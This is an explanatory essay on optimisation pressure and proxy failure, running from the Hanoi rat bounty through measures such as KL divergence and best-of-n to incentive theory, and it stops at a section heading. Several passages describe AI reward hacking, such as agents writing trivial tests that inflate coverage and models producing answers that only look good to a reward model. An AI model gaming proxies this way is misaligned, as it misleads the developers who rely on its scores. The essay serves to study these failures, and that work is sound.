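# Optimisation pressure: what it is, what raises it, and what it does to a proxy

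## What is optimisation pressure, and what does it act on?

Optimisation pressure is the total effort spent on raising a proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a target, which is something people want but cannot easily measure. Exam scores are a proxy for learning, and quarterly returns are a proxy for a company's value. In AI training, the numerical reward is a proxy for the behaviour developers want. Proxies often work well enough while nobody is trying to raise them, but once people or machines start trying, the proxy and target may diverge. We can use the concept of optimisation pressure to ask how much this divergence depends on the amount of effort.

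### The rat bounty in Hanoi

A pest-control scheme in Hanoi in 1902 had all the parts. The city was under French rule, and bubonic plague was spreading from southern China. Researchers had recently identified rats and their fleas as carriers, and rats had colonised the new sewers under the French Quarter. The sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike, and the city offered the public a bounty.

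Michael Vann, the historian who came across the daily kill reports in a French colonial archive, told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they paid for tails instead, at about a penny each. The reports start with a few hundred rats a day in April. Soon 7,000 to 14,000 a day was not unusual, and the highest daily count was more than 20,000, Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. After about three months, officials noticed rats without tails outside the city. They then found villages where people farmed rats for the bounty, cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed more. Smugglers were bringing in others from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

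The target was a smaller rat population in the city, which was itself a means of keeping the plague out. The proxy was the number of tails handed in. The optimiser is whatever raises the proxy, in this case the residents who caught, bred and smuggled rats. The gap is the difference between the proxy and the target on a common scale. Here it is the number of rats the city had lost according to the tail count, minus the number it had really lost. A rat killed in the sewers adds one to both numbers, while a farmed rat adds one only to the tail count.

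We don't know how large the gap became, because nobody counted the living rats. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with the Hanoi case and write that the rat population surged when the programme ended, as breeders released their now worthless rats. Vann does not mention this surge when summarising the case in the two interviews. The evidence for the farms and the tailless rats is stronger, and they are enough to show that the tail count rose in ways that did nothing for the target.

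The city could hardly have paid for the target itself. John and colleagues give several reasons why anyone pursuing a complex goal ends up with a proxy. The city could not feasibly have counted its rats continuously, and even a perfect count would not have shown which resident deserved the money. To design a flawless proxy, officials would also have had to foresee every response to the bounty, including rat farms. And anyone who has to rank options consistently needs a single scale, however many considerations go into it.

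### What makes up the pressure

In Hanoi, the pressure was all the work that went into producing tails: the hours in the sewers, the feeding of captive rats, the carrying and the cutting. This work is an input, distinct from the number of tails produced, the number of rats left in the city, and the gap between those two numbers on a common scale. A clumsy catcher, for example, can work hard and deliver very few tails.

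Incentives determine how much effort goes into the proxy, capability determines what each unit of effort achieves, and time determines how long the effort can continue. The penny per tail, the knowledge of how to breed rats and the three months before officials found the farms all added to the pressure on the tail count. An hour's work by a practised breeder surely added more pressure than an hour's work by a beginner, though which units to measure pressure in is a separate problem.

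The same factors appear in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), which models researchers who compete on a measurable score. Rewarding the score leads them to make more attempts to raise it, and AI makes each attempt easier. Either change enlarges the search, even if no researcher becomes less honest.

### Two meanings of "pressure"

The word "pressure" entered this discussion through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. They picked a measure of the money supply that had kept a stable relationship with national income, and tried to control it in order to control inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it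 ...", as he recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (Goodhart, 2025).

Pressure here meant that the authorities were using the relationship as a policy tool. It was all or nothing, since a central bank either targeted a given measure of money or did not. The remark had no theory behind it, and *Goodhart's law* describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. But the observation was a good one. An oil shock and high inflation might have upset any monetary relationship in those years, yet the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. Selection alone would produce some of this, because a bank that picks the most stable-looking of several relationships will tend to pick one whose past stability was partly luck. There is also some comparative evidence for a change in behaviour. *On Some Recent Developments in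 Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, reports work by Andersen on several developed economies, in each of which the targeted measure related to the wider economy differently from the untargeted ones. Goodhart adds that the authorities may change their behaviour too. They want to be seen to hit a target they have announced, and may overlook manipulation that helps them claim success.

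The better-known wording came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the proxy, the measure itself once people aim at it. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) discusses the spread of audit in British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, ties the sentence to examination performance. Her version spreads more easily than Goodhart's because it no longer mentions statistics or control. Neither version mentions the amount of effort, so neither helps answer whether twice the effort does twice the damage, or any further damage at all.

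John and colleagues use "pressure" in a second sense, to mean a push towards divergence between proxy and goal that arises whenever someone uses an imperfect proxy to reward or select. Two conditions produce it: feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for those who receive it, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Higher stakes make the push stronger.

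Optimisation pressure, in the sense of effort, can be high even when the push towards a particular behaviour is weak. If Hanoi had paid only for rats that an inspector saw killed in the sewers, residents might have worked just as hard, but the push towards farming rats would have been weak. AI researchers mostly use the term to mean something like effort or intensity. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) ties optimisation pressure to how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as a parameter that loosens or tightens the constraints on an agent.

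John and colleagues build a four-part scheme around their version and apply it well beyond human institutions. The application to addiction is original to them.

| Part | Meaning | Hanoi | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Pursues a goal by giving feedback | Colonial government | The brain's system for prioritising behaviour |
| Goal | The state the regulator seeks | Fewer rats | The person's wellbeing |
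| Proxy | What the feedback depends on | Tails delivered | Dopamine signals |
| Agent | What the feedback acts on | Residents | Neural representations of actions, competing for resources |

The last column carries their argument that proxy failure needs no intention to cheat. Many addictive drugs raise the dopamine signal directly, and the brain comes to overvalue whatever led to the drug. Nobody inside the brain is gaming anything. The same can happen under blind selection: if variants arise at random and the ones with the highest proxy score survive, the process will sooner or later hit on the cheapest way to a high score, whatever that does to the goal. (In such a case the agents are passive, and the optimiser is the selection process.)

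Optimisation pressure does not always make a proxy fail. John and colleagues stress that failure is often partial and that other forces can limit it. A manager may notice the problem, a rival firm may take the customers, or the proxy may depend so directly on the goal that nobody can fake it. They also propose that more complex systems leave more room for the proxy and the goal to diverge, but they describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

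### How AI developers raise a proxy

In machine learning the optimiser is usually an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and receives a numerical reward, which is the proxy. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters, called weights, to make high-reward outputs more likely. This process repeats over many rounds, and more rounds mean more pressure.

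*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checking programs as sources of the score. A checking program suits a task like code, which either passes its tests or fails them. There is no such test for the quality of an essay, so developers commonly collect human judgements, for example by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it predicts judgements imperfectly, and the judges themselves can be wrong. An answer that merely looks good may therefore score as well as one that is good. Reward hacking means raising the score in such a way without serving the target.

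Best-of-*n* selection doesn't change the model's weights. The system produces *n* candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This raises the proxy for the same reason that one roll of a die averages 3.5 but the best of three rolls averages almost 5. Part of the winning score may likewise be luck, or a reward model error in that answer's favour. Researchers do something similar by hand when they try many settings of a program and report only the best result. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review* uses this case to show how an independent rerun can fail to reproduce a reported gain.

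Developers can also revise the instructions a model receives without changing its weights or the number of candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares training, selection and prompt optimisation as ways to pursue the same proxy reward. Exploits spread differently under each method. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of later answers, but because it is text, people can inspect it and roll it back.

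### Three claims that often run together

People who say that a proxy "breaks down" under pressure may mean that the gap between proxy and target grows, that the correlation between them weakens, or that the target gets worse. These claims are independent enough that each needs its own evidence.

In an invented example, a school prepares its pupils for an exam. A long interview with an expert could establish what the pupils really know, on the same 100-point scale as the exam.

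| Hours of preparation | Average exam score (proxy) | Average knowledge (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 80 | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| 120 | 88 | 69 | 19 |

The gap between exam score and knowledge grows at every step, but so does the pupils' knowledge. Anyone who took the score at face value would be badly misled about how much the pupils had learnt, but would be right that the preparation had helped them. Now suppose the school replaces ordinary lessons with drill on past papers, so that 160 hours yield a score of 94 and knowledge of 64. This is the first point at which the target falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is over-optimisation.

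Correlation depends on the differences between pupils, not on their average. If preparation lifts every pupil's score exactly 19 points above their knowledge, the correlation stays perfect and the examination still ranks the pupils correctly. John and colleagues allow for this when they observe that some proxies remain informative even as they inflate. If instead only some pupils have a coach who knows the examiners' habits, the ranking becomes less reliable, even if everyone has learnt something.

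Much of the literature mixes these claims or uses only one. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* summarises earlier work as showing that the gap widens with pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines when the proxy score stops tracking the true goal as attention narrows to the systems that score highest. The survey of reward hacking cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimising the proxy make expected performance on the true reward strictly worse. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), however, separates two of the claims. Its example of a weakening correlation is a demand for fast code, which goes with good engineering under normal effort but yields unmaintainable programs when an agent pursues speed hard. Its example of actual harm past a threshold is a demand for test coverage, met with trivial tests that run every line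 but check no logic.

A correlation between proxy and target in past data is weak evidence of how optimising the proxy will affect the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy score is also the best one for the target. It adds that this does not mean stronger optimisation always lowers the target. The proxy score is more predictable. *Optimizing the Score* notes that, for an idealised optimiser, the best attainable proxy score can never fall as the optimiser gets more room to move away from its starting point. The target may rise or fall, depending on the proxy, the options open to the optimiser and the environment it works in.

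In Hanoi, the farms are good evidence that the tail count overstated the real reduction in rats. The evidence about the target is much weaker, since only the reported surge after the payments stopped suggests that the bounty left the city with more rats than it would otherwise have had.

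## How can optimisation pressure be measured?

In Hanoi, twice as many tails in a day could mean that people had worked twice as hard or that they had become better at breeding rats. AI researchers have better instruments but face the same ambiguity, because they use three different kinds of measure for "optimisation". They measure effort by counting training steps or candidate answers, movement by how far a system's behaviour has shifted from where it started, and results by the proxy score it reached.

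### How unlikely was the result?

The best-known proposal is a measure of results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from worst to best. We count the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

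optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a machine has 1,024 possible settings and an engineer finds the best one. Only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, so the engineer has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. The fourth-best setting would score 8 bits, because 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256, and 256 is 2 to the power of 8. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the result. If some outcomes are more likely than others, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes at least as good as the result instead of counting them. Ten bits then means that the chance of doing this well without an optimiser was 1 in 1,024.

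The score depends on how we rank outcomes. The residents of Hanoi achieved many bits if we rank outcomes by tails delivered, but they may have achieved hardly any if we rank them by how few rats were left in the city.

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate. He also noted that it is unclear where to start counting. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, for example, did their optimising once, whereas the machine had to optimise afresh in every game.

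### Power is not effort

A commenter on the post objected that the metric "contains no reference to the number of trials". An engineer who tests all 1,024 settings and one who finds the best on the first attempt both score 10 bits.

Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks. The first is to write 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. The second is to write 10 million digits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easier only because a human sees the short program at once. Someone who guessed whole strings at random, and learned only whether each guess had passed, would find it harder than the second.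 This is a fair defence of the bits as a measure of improbability, but it also implies that difficulty depends on who is searching and how, which the bits do not measure.

An optimiser can also take extreme actions and still score only a few bits. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads has an even chance of success by default, so it can score no more than about 1 bit. It would still score about 1 bit if it vaporised the coin and then used the energy of a star to keep checking that the coin was gone.

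When a reader raised a similar worry about searches over easy and difficult landscapes, Yudkowsky answered that the worry was about effort, which he was not measuring. A later comment distinguished effort from power. Power is an optimiser's observed effect on the world, whatever search produced it. Effort, which the commenter says people sometimes call pressure, depends heavily on the searcher, and is roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses. If testing a setting costs £5, the engineer who tries all 1,024 spends £5,120, and one who finds the best setting after 20 tests spends £100. Both have the same power, but the first uses about 50 times as much effort.

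A reply in *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the measure already accounts for resources implicitly, because an AI with too little memory or time to finish its calculations will achieve nothing and score zero. That is true of a machine that fails for lack of resources, but the argument doesn't cover two machines that both succeed when one uses far more resources than the other.

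Repetition also separates the pressure a system exerts from the system's power. One commenter imagined a robot that solves a small puzzle. If we add up the bits over two runs, the total doubles, although the robot is no more powerful. The commenter thought the doubling might make sense for pressure, if not for power.

### Measures based on utility

A preference ordering shows which outcomes are better but not by how much. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count as more optimisation when that outcome is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a measure that reflects this difference, using a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.

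The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, should therefore not change a measure of optimisation pressure. The measure should also not depend heavily on irrelevant details, such as how bad the worst conceivable outcome is.

The candidates in the post each fail on one of these points. The first measures what share of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, but that share changes when we add a constant to every utility. The second avoids this by measuring each utility from the worst outcome upwards, but then an impossible outcome can change the score. If three outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely and the optimiser gets the 10, that outcome accounts for two-thirds of the default expected utility above the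 minimum, which gives 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 lowers the share to about one-third and raises the score to 1.58 bits. The third candidate, derived from work by John Wentworth, translates utility into probabilities, but its bits are really units of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the score.

The post leaves the search open, and its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives a reason for pessimism. It sets out seven conditions for a measure. Six are stated formally and cover matters such as rescaling, continuity and a score of zero when expected utility has not changed. Any measure that meets these six is just expected utility on some fixed scale. It therefore seems to fail the seventh condition, that a measure should offer something more interesting than expected utility itself. Because this last condition is informal, the sequel treats the result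 as moderately strong evidence against the project rather than proof.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested dropping one of the six conditions, the one that requires a gamble's score to equal the average score of its outcomes. His proposal starts with a neutral measure of how much an action disturbs the world. It then defines the amount of optimisation as the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well as the action did, so any extra disturbance doesn't count.

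Even a perfect utility-based measure would not measure pressure. One commenter compares taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, a measure that follows expected utility must score it higher, even if the robbery is harder to carry out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a later paper co-written by one of the same researchers, measures how far behaviour is directed at a goal, which is also different from effort.

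All of these measures also need a default, meaning the probabilities of different outcomes if nobody optimises. Constructing it can take most of the effort. Another commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco represents different amounts of optimisation in the two places. Researchers largely avoid this problem with language models, because the model already gives a probability to every possible answer before optimisation, and they can use those probabilities as the default.

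### Counting the work

The most direct way to measure effort in an AI experiment is to count what the optimiser did. One count is of training steps, each of which is one update of the model's weights. Step counts from different runs are hard to compare, because a step can change the weights a little or a lot and can use a few examples or thousands. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, puts different methods on a common scale.

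In best-of-*n* selection, *n* also measures effort, because each extra candidate must be generated and scored. For prompt optimisation, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists search compute, tokens, edits and examples as typical budgets. The amount of editing is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a one-line instruction can alter it substantially while a long addition may have little effect.

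The amount of work an optimiser does is not a measure of how well it optimises. Manheim (2019), in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, criticises a simple model in which an optimiser samples points at random and keeps the best. In this model, sampling 2ⁿ points counts as *n* bits of optimisation, so more points always mean more optimisation. But most real optimisers search differently. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly checks which direction improves the score locally and moves that way. It usually needs far fewer evaluations than random sampling.

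Suppose a proxy score has a single smooth peak across a million possible designs. Testing every design takes a million evaluations, while following the slope upwards might take fifty. Both searches find the same top-scoring design, so both exert about 20 bits of optimisation power on Yudkowsky's measure. Judged by search time, the exhaustive search would appear to have applied much more pressure to the proxy.

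Manheim suggests looking for extreme proxy values, or for extreme inputs, such as a rocket design with far less structural weight than any engineers have tested. These are signs that selection has been strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases, where the proxy may no longer follow the target. He concludes that a long search is not in itself a sign of extreme results, because its length may be due to the problem or to an inefficient method.

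Manheim is right about comparisons between optimisers, but within one method, with everything else fixed, more search is still more effort, and experimenters can deliberately vary the amount of search. His alternatives also have a problem. If we define pressure by how extreme the proxy score is, "more pressure raises the proxy" becomes true by definition, and no experiment can test it.

### KL divergence: how far has the system moved?

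The most common yardstick in research on reward models is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the probabilities that the optimised system gives to its possible outputs with the probabilities before optimisation. If *p* is the starting distribution and *q* the optimised one, then

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = the average of ln [*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*)] over outputs *y* drawn from *q*

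With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability, and training makes it answer yes 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the direction has to be stated.

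For best-of-*n* selection there is a simple formula. Selection depends only on how candidates rank, so we can replace each score by its rank *u* between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means better than 90% of what the model produces. If scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur, the ranks of ordinary answers spread evenly and have density 1 everywhere. The best of *n* candidates has density *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*, and the average of ln *u* for the winning candidate is −1/*n*. Hence

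KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The table compares this formula with the true value for a model with only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one-half.

| Candidates (*n*) | Formula (nats) | True value with two equally likely answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 |

The effort rises a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but the movement rises less than sixfold, even when calculated with the formula. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) notes that best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats and therefore suits only small amounts of optimisation.

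The last column shows that the formula can overstate the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound, although researchers had long treated it as exact for language models. The two-answer model is their example. In that model, best-of-*n* returns the bad answer only if all *n* draws are bad. Once the good answer is nearly certain, adding candidates changes almost nothing, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

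The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the candidates. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. For long essays, where δ might be one in a billion, the bound is about 0.002 nats at *n* = 1,000. For a multiple-choice question where the model picks the top-scoring option a fifth of the time, the true divergence levels off at ln 5, about 1.6 nats, as *n* grows, while the formula keeps rising.

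The KL divergence also depends heavily on its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds several divergences for best-of-*n*. Swapping the two distributions changes the KL bound to *n* − 1 − ln *n*, which raises it from 3.6 to about 94 nats at *n* = 100.

### Cut-offs and penalties

Some selection works by a cut-off, such as keeping only answers in the top 1% by proxy score. OpenAI explains that the divergence is then minus the logarithm of the share kept, so a 1% cut-off gives a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 gives a smaller divergence, 3.6 nats, because the best of 100 random answers falls outside the top 1% more than a third of the time.

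The share of answers kept measures how selective the choice was. Keeping the top 1% corresponds to 6.6 bits. Yudkowsky's optimisation power is also 6.6 bits for an answer exactly at the cut-off when the proxy ranks the answers, so the measures of movement and result agree in this case. Neither determines the effort required. Random sampling needs 100 draws on average to find an answer in the top 1%, but a system that has learned what the reward model scores highly may produce one at the first attempt.

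In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as a safeguard. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the usual objective, in which the algorithm maximises

average reward − λ × KL(optimised model ‖ starting model)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and a larger λ penalises movement more heavily. It is a setting, not a measure of effort, movement or result, and its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by *e* to the power of reward ÷ λ and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving λ, so a penalty strength of 0.1 is hard to interpret without the reward scale. Even when the scale is known, a training run that stops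 early may not come near the ideal solution.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set λ, the weight on the penalty for distance from the starting model, to zero in nearly all the reinforcement learning experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and the pressure grew anyway as training went on. Their training algorithm still has a built-in penalty for departing from a recent version of the model, which controls how fast the model changes but limits its distance from the starting model only indirectly.

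### Which measures allow comparison across methods?

KL divergence is a natural candidate for a common scale because researchers can in principle compute or estimate it for any method that changes a model's outputs. OpenAI's April 2022 post, by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, describes it as a measure of "how much optimization we have done" but warns that "not all nats are equal". That October, Gao and colleagues went further and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different algorithms.

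*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps gives about a hundred times the divergence. Ten times as many candidates in best-of-*n* adds at most 2.3 nats. The paper also gives a more general reason why KL is an imperfect measure of optimisation. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as adopting new phrasing that the reward model ignores, and this raises KL without raising the proxy or the target. A very small change in the right place can also have a large effect on behaviour while adding little KL. Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure would discount the changes unrelated to the reward, but it still measures the result of optimisation.

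Some researchers still use KL as a measure of effort. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a cap on KL both "optimization effort" and a constraint on "optimization pressure". They find that the same form of curve fits both best-of-*n* and a method that reweights the starting model's answers towards high reward. This supports using KL as a scale within each method, but it does not establish that a nat of KL takes the same effort or produces the same improvement in both.

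The proxy score is another possible measure of optimisation pressure. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, they looked considerably more alike. The score is therefore useful for comparing what happens to the target once the proxy has reached a given level, as long as both methods use the same proxy. It doesn't measure how much optimisation each method needed to reach that level.

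| Measure | What it measures | Where a comparison is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Effort | Runs of one algorithm with the same model and settings |
| Compute | Effort | Any methods, as a cost only |
| *n* in best-of-*n* | Effort | Selections from the same model |
| Share kept | Movement and result | Selections from the same starting outputs by the same proxy |
| Penalty strength | None of the three; it is a setting | Runs with the same algorithm, reward scale and length |
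| KL divergence | Movement | Any methods with the same starting model, as distance only |
| Proxy score | Result | Any methods with the same proxy |
| Optimisation power | Result | Any methods with the same outcomes, ordering and default |

Compute is the only one of these that measures effort on a scale shared by different methods, but it does not account for how skilfully a method uses that effort. For a single method, an experimenter can vary the number of steps or *n* and observe how the proxy and the target change. When comparing two methods, it is safest to start from the same model, use the same proxy, and report compute, KL and proxy score separately.

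## How do incentives raise the pressure?

An incentive is the change in a person's payoff when the proxy rises by one unit. In Hanoi, it was about a penny per rat tail. A fixed salary, however generous, gives nobody a reason to deliver more tails. Larger incentives usually raise optimisation pressure because people work longer or harder. They also change which work people do, and this causes much of the damage.

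### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about teachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The standard economic theory of the time did little to address the second worry, because it gave each worker only one task.

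In their model, a worker (the agent) chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. These efforts benefit an employer (the principal), who may be unable to observe the benefit. They also produce measurable signals, with some random noise. The employer offers a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of each signal, and the worker chooses the efforts that give the best balance between pay and the personal cost of working. The employer foresees this choice and sets the bonuses to maximise

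benefit to the employer − worker's cost of effort − ½ × *r* × variance of the worker's pay

where *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The fixed sum drops out because it only divides the surplus between them. The last term is a reason to keep bonuses small when the signal is noisy, but the problem of divided effort arises even if *r* is zero.

Here is an invented case. A teacher divides her weekly preparation between basic skills, which the exam measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't. She enjoys the work, so each hour on either task is worth £6 to her. If she spends *m* hours on basics and *u* hours on reasoning, the cost in tiredness is ½*m*² + ½*u*² + ½*mu* pounds. The final term makes the tasks compete, since every hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. An hour on basics raises the class's score by one point, and the school pays a bonus per point. She adds hours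 to each task until another hour would cost as much as it brings in:

*m* + ½*u* = 6 + bonus, and *u* + ½*m* = 6

Pupils need both skills, so suppose that what they learn is the square root of *m* × *u*.

| Bonus per point | Hours on basics | Hours on reasoning | Total hours | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 |
| £1.50 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4.2 |
| £3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4.0 |
| £6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

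A £3 bonus raises the hours the teacher spends on basics from four to eight. Two of the four extra hours are new work, and the teacher takes the other two from reasoning. The exam score goes up, but the pupils learn no more than they did without a bonus. A £1.50 bonus does help them, because they still gain more from the extra work on basics than they lose from the reduced work on reasoning.

The result depends on the competition between the tasks. Without the ½*mu* term, the teacher would spend six hours on reasoning regardless of the bonus, and every increase in the bonus would add to learning. If preparing basics made it easier to prepare reasoning, the bonus would increase the time spent on both.

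Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on a harsher case, in which an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Even a tiny bonus for one task then draws all the effort away from an unrewarded one. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer either task and can divide the hours as the employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract as long as people will do some work without a bonus, even when the employer can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to pay. In general, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for any activity that competes with it.

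The employer can also limit the damage without changing the bonus, by restricting what else workers do on company time or by redesigning jobs. If one teacher takes basic skills and another takes reasoning, the school can pay the first a strong bonus without drawing the second away from reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the same logic explains why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff when sales performance is hard to measure. These patterns fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the incentive, because firms choose their contracts for many reasons.

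### Do the proxy and the target respond to the same actions?

A bonus can also misdirect effort within a single job. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who may try for one when the situation calls for something else. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analysed contracts that base pay on something other than the employer's real objective. He showed that they generally fail to give ideal incentives even when the worker doesn't mind risk, and that their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by how distorted and how risky they are.

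Suppose a support worker can put effort into easy or difficult calls. One unit of effort on easy calls closes three tickets and is worth £1 to the firm. One unit on difficult calls closes one ticket and is worth £3. Effort on each kind of call costs the worker half the square of that effort.

If the firm pays £1 per ticket, the worker puts three units of effort into easy calls and one into difficult calls. This costs the worker £5 and benefits the firm by £6. If the firm could pay for the true value instead, the worker would put one unit into easy calls and three into difficult calls. This would also cost the worker £5 but would benefit the firm by £10. Total effort is four units either way, so the £4 loss comes entirely from where the effort goes.

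With the worse measure, a smaller bonus works better. At 60p per ticket, the benefit exceeds the cost by £1.80, compared with £1 at the full rate. If closing tickets had nothing to do with what the firm valued, the best bonus would be zero.

The value of a bonus for closing tickets depends on how the number of tickets closed and the quality of service each change when a given person starts working towards it, not on whether staff who closed many tickets in the past served customers well.

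### Can a scoring rule favour useful effort?

So far the employer has chosen only how much to pay for a given measure. Someone who grades people on several measures can also choose how to weight them. Computer scientists have asked when some choice of weights will lead people to do useful work rather than game the score.

Suppose a student has a fixed amount of time, and the teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds two points to each score, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test score only, and an hour of copying adds three points to the homework score only. A grade based on the test alone would therefore favour cheating. If the grade instead gives each score half the weight, an hour of studying adds two points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only one and a half, so the student does best by studying.

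Whether a grading rule can get the student to study depends on whether cheating and copying can produce the same scores in less time. Matching an hour of studying takes two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so studying is faster. If studying added only one point an hour to each score, matching it would take 40 minutes. The student could then get higher scores on both by cheating and copying than by studying for the same time, and no grading rule that rewards higher scores could prevent this. It can be proved that if any such rule can produce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too, and the weights can be computed efficiently.

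In this model, the weights only affect how the student divides a fixed number of hours, all of which go towards the grade, so doubling every weight changes nothing. In practice, higher stakes do make the student work more hours, but the student still spends them on whatever the rule favours. The teacher must also know the conversion rates, which can change. If a new tool let the student gain five points per hour from cheating or copying, the replacement would take 48 minutes, and no set of weights would work.

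### What happened when schools raised the stakes

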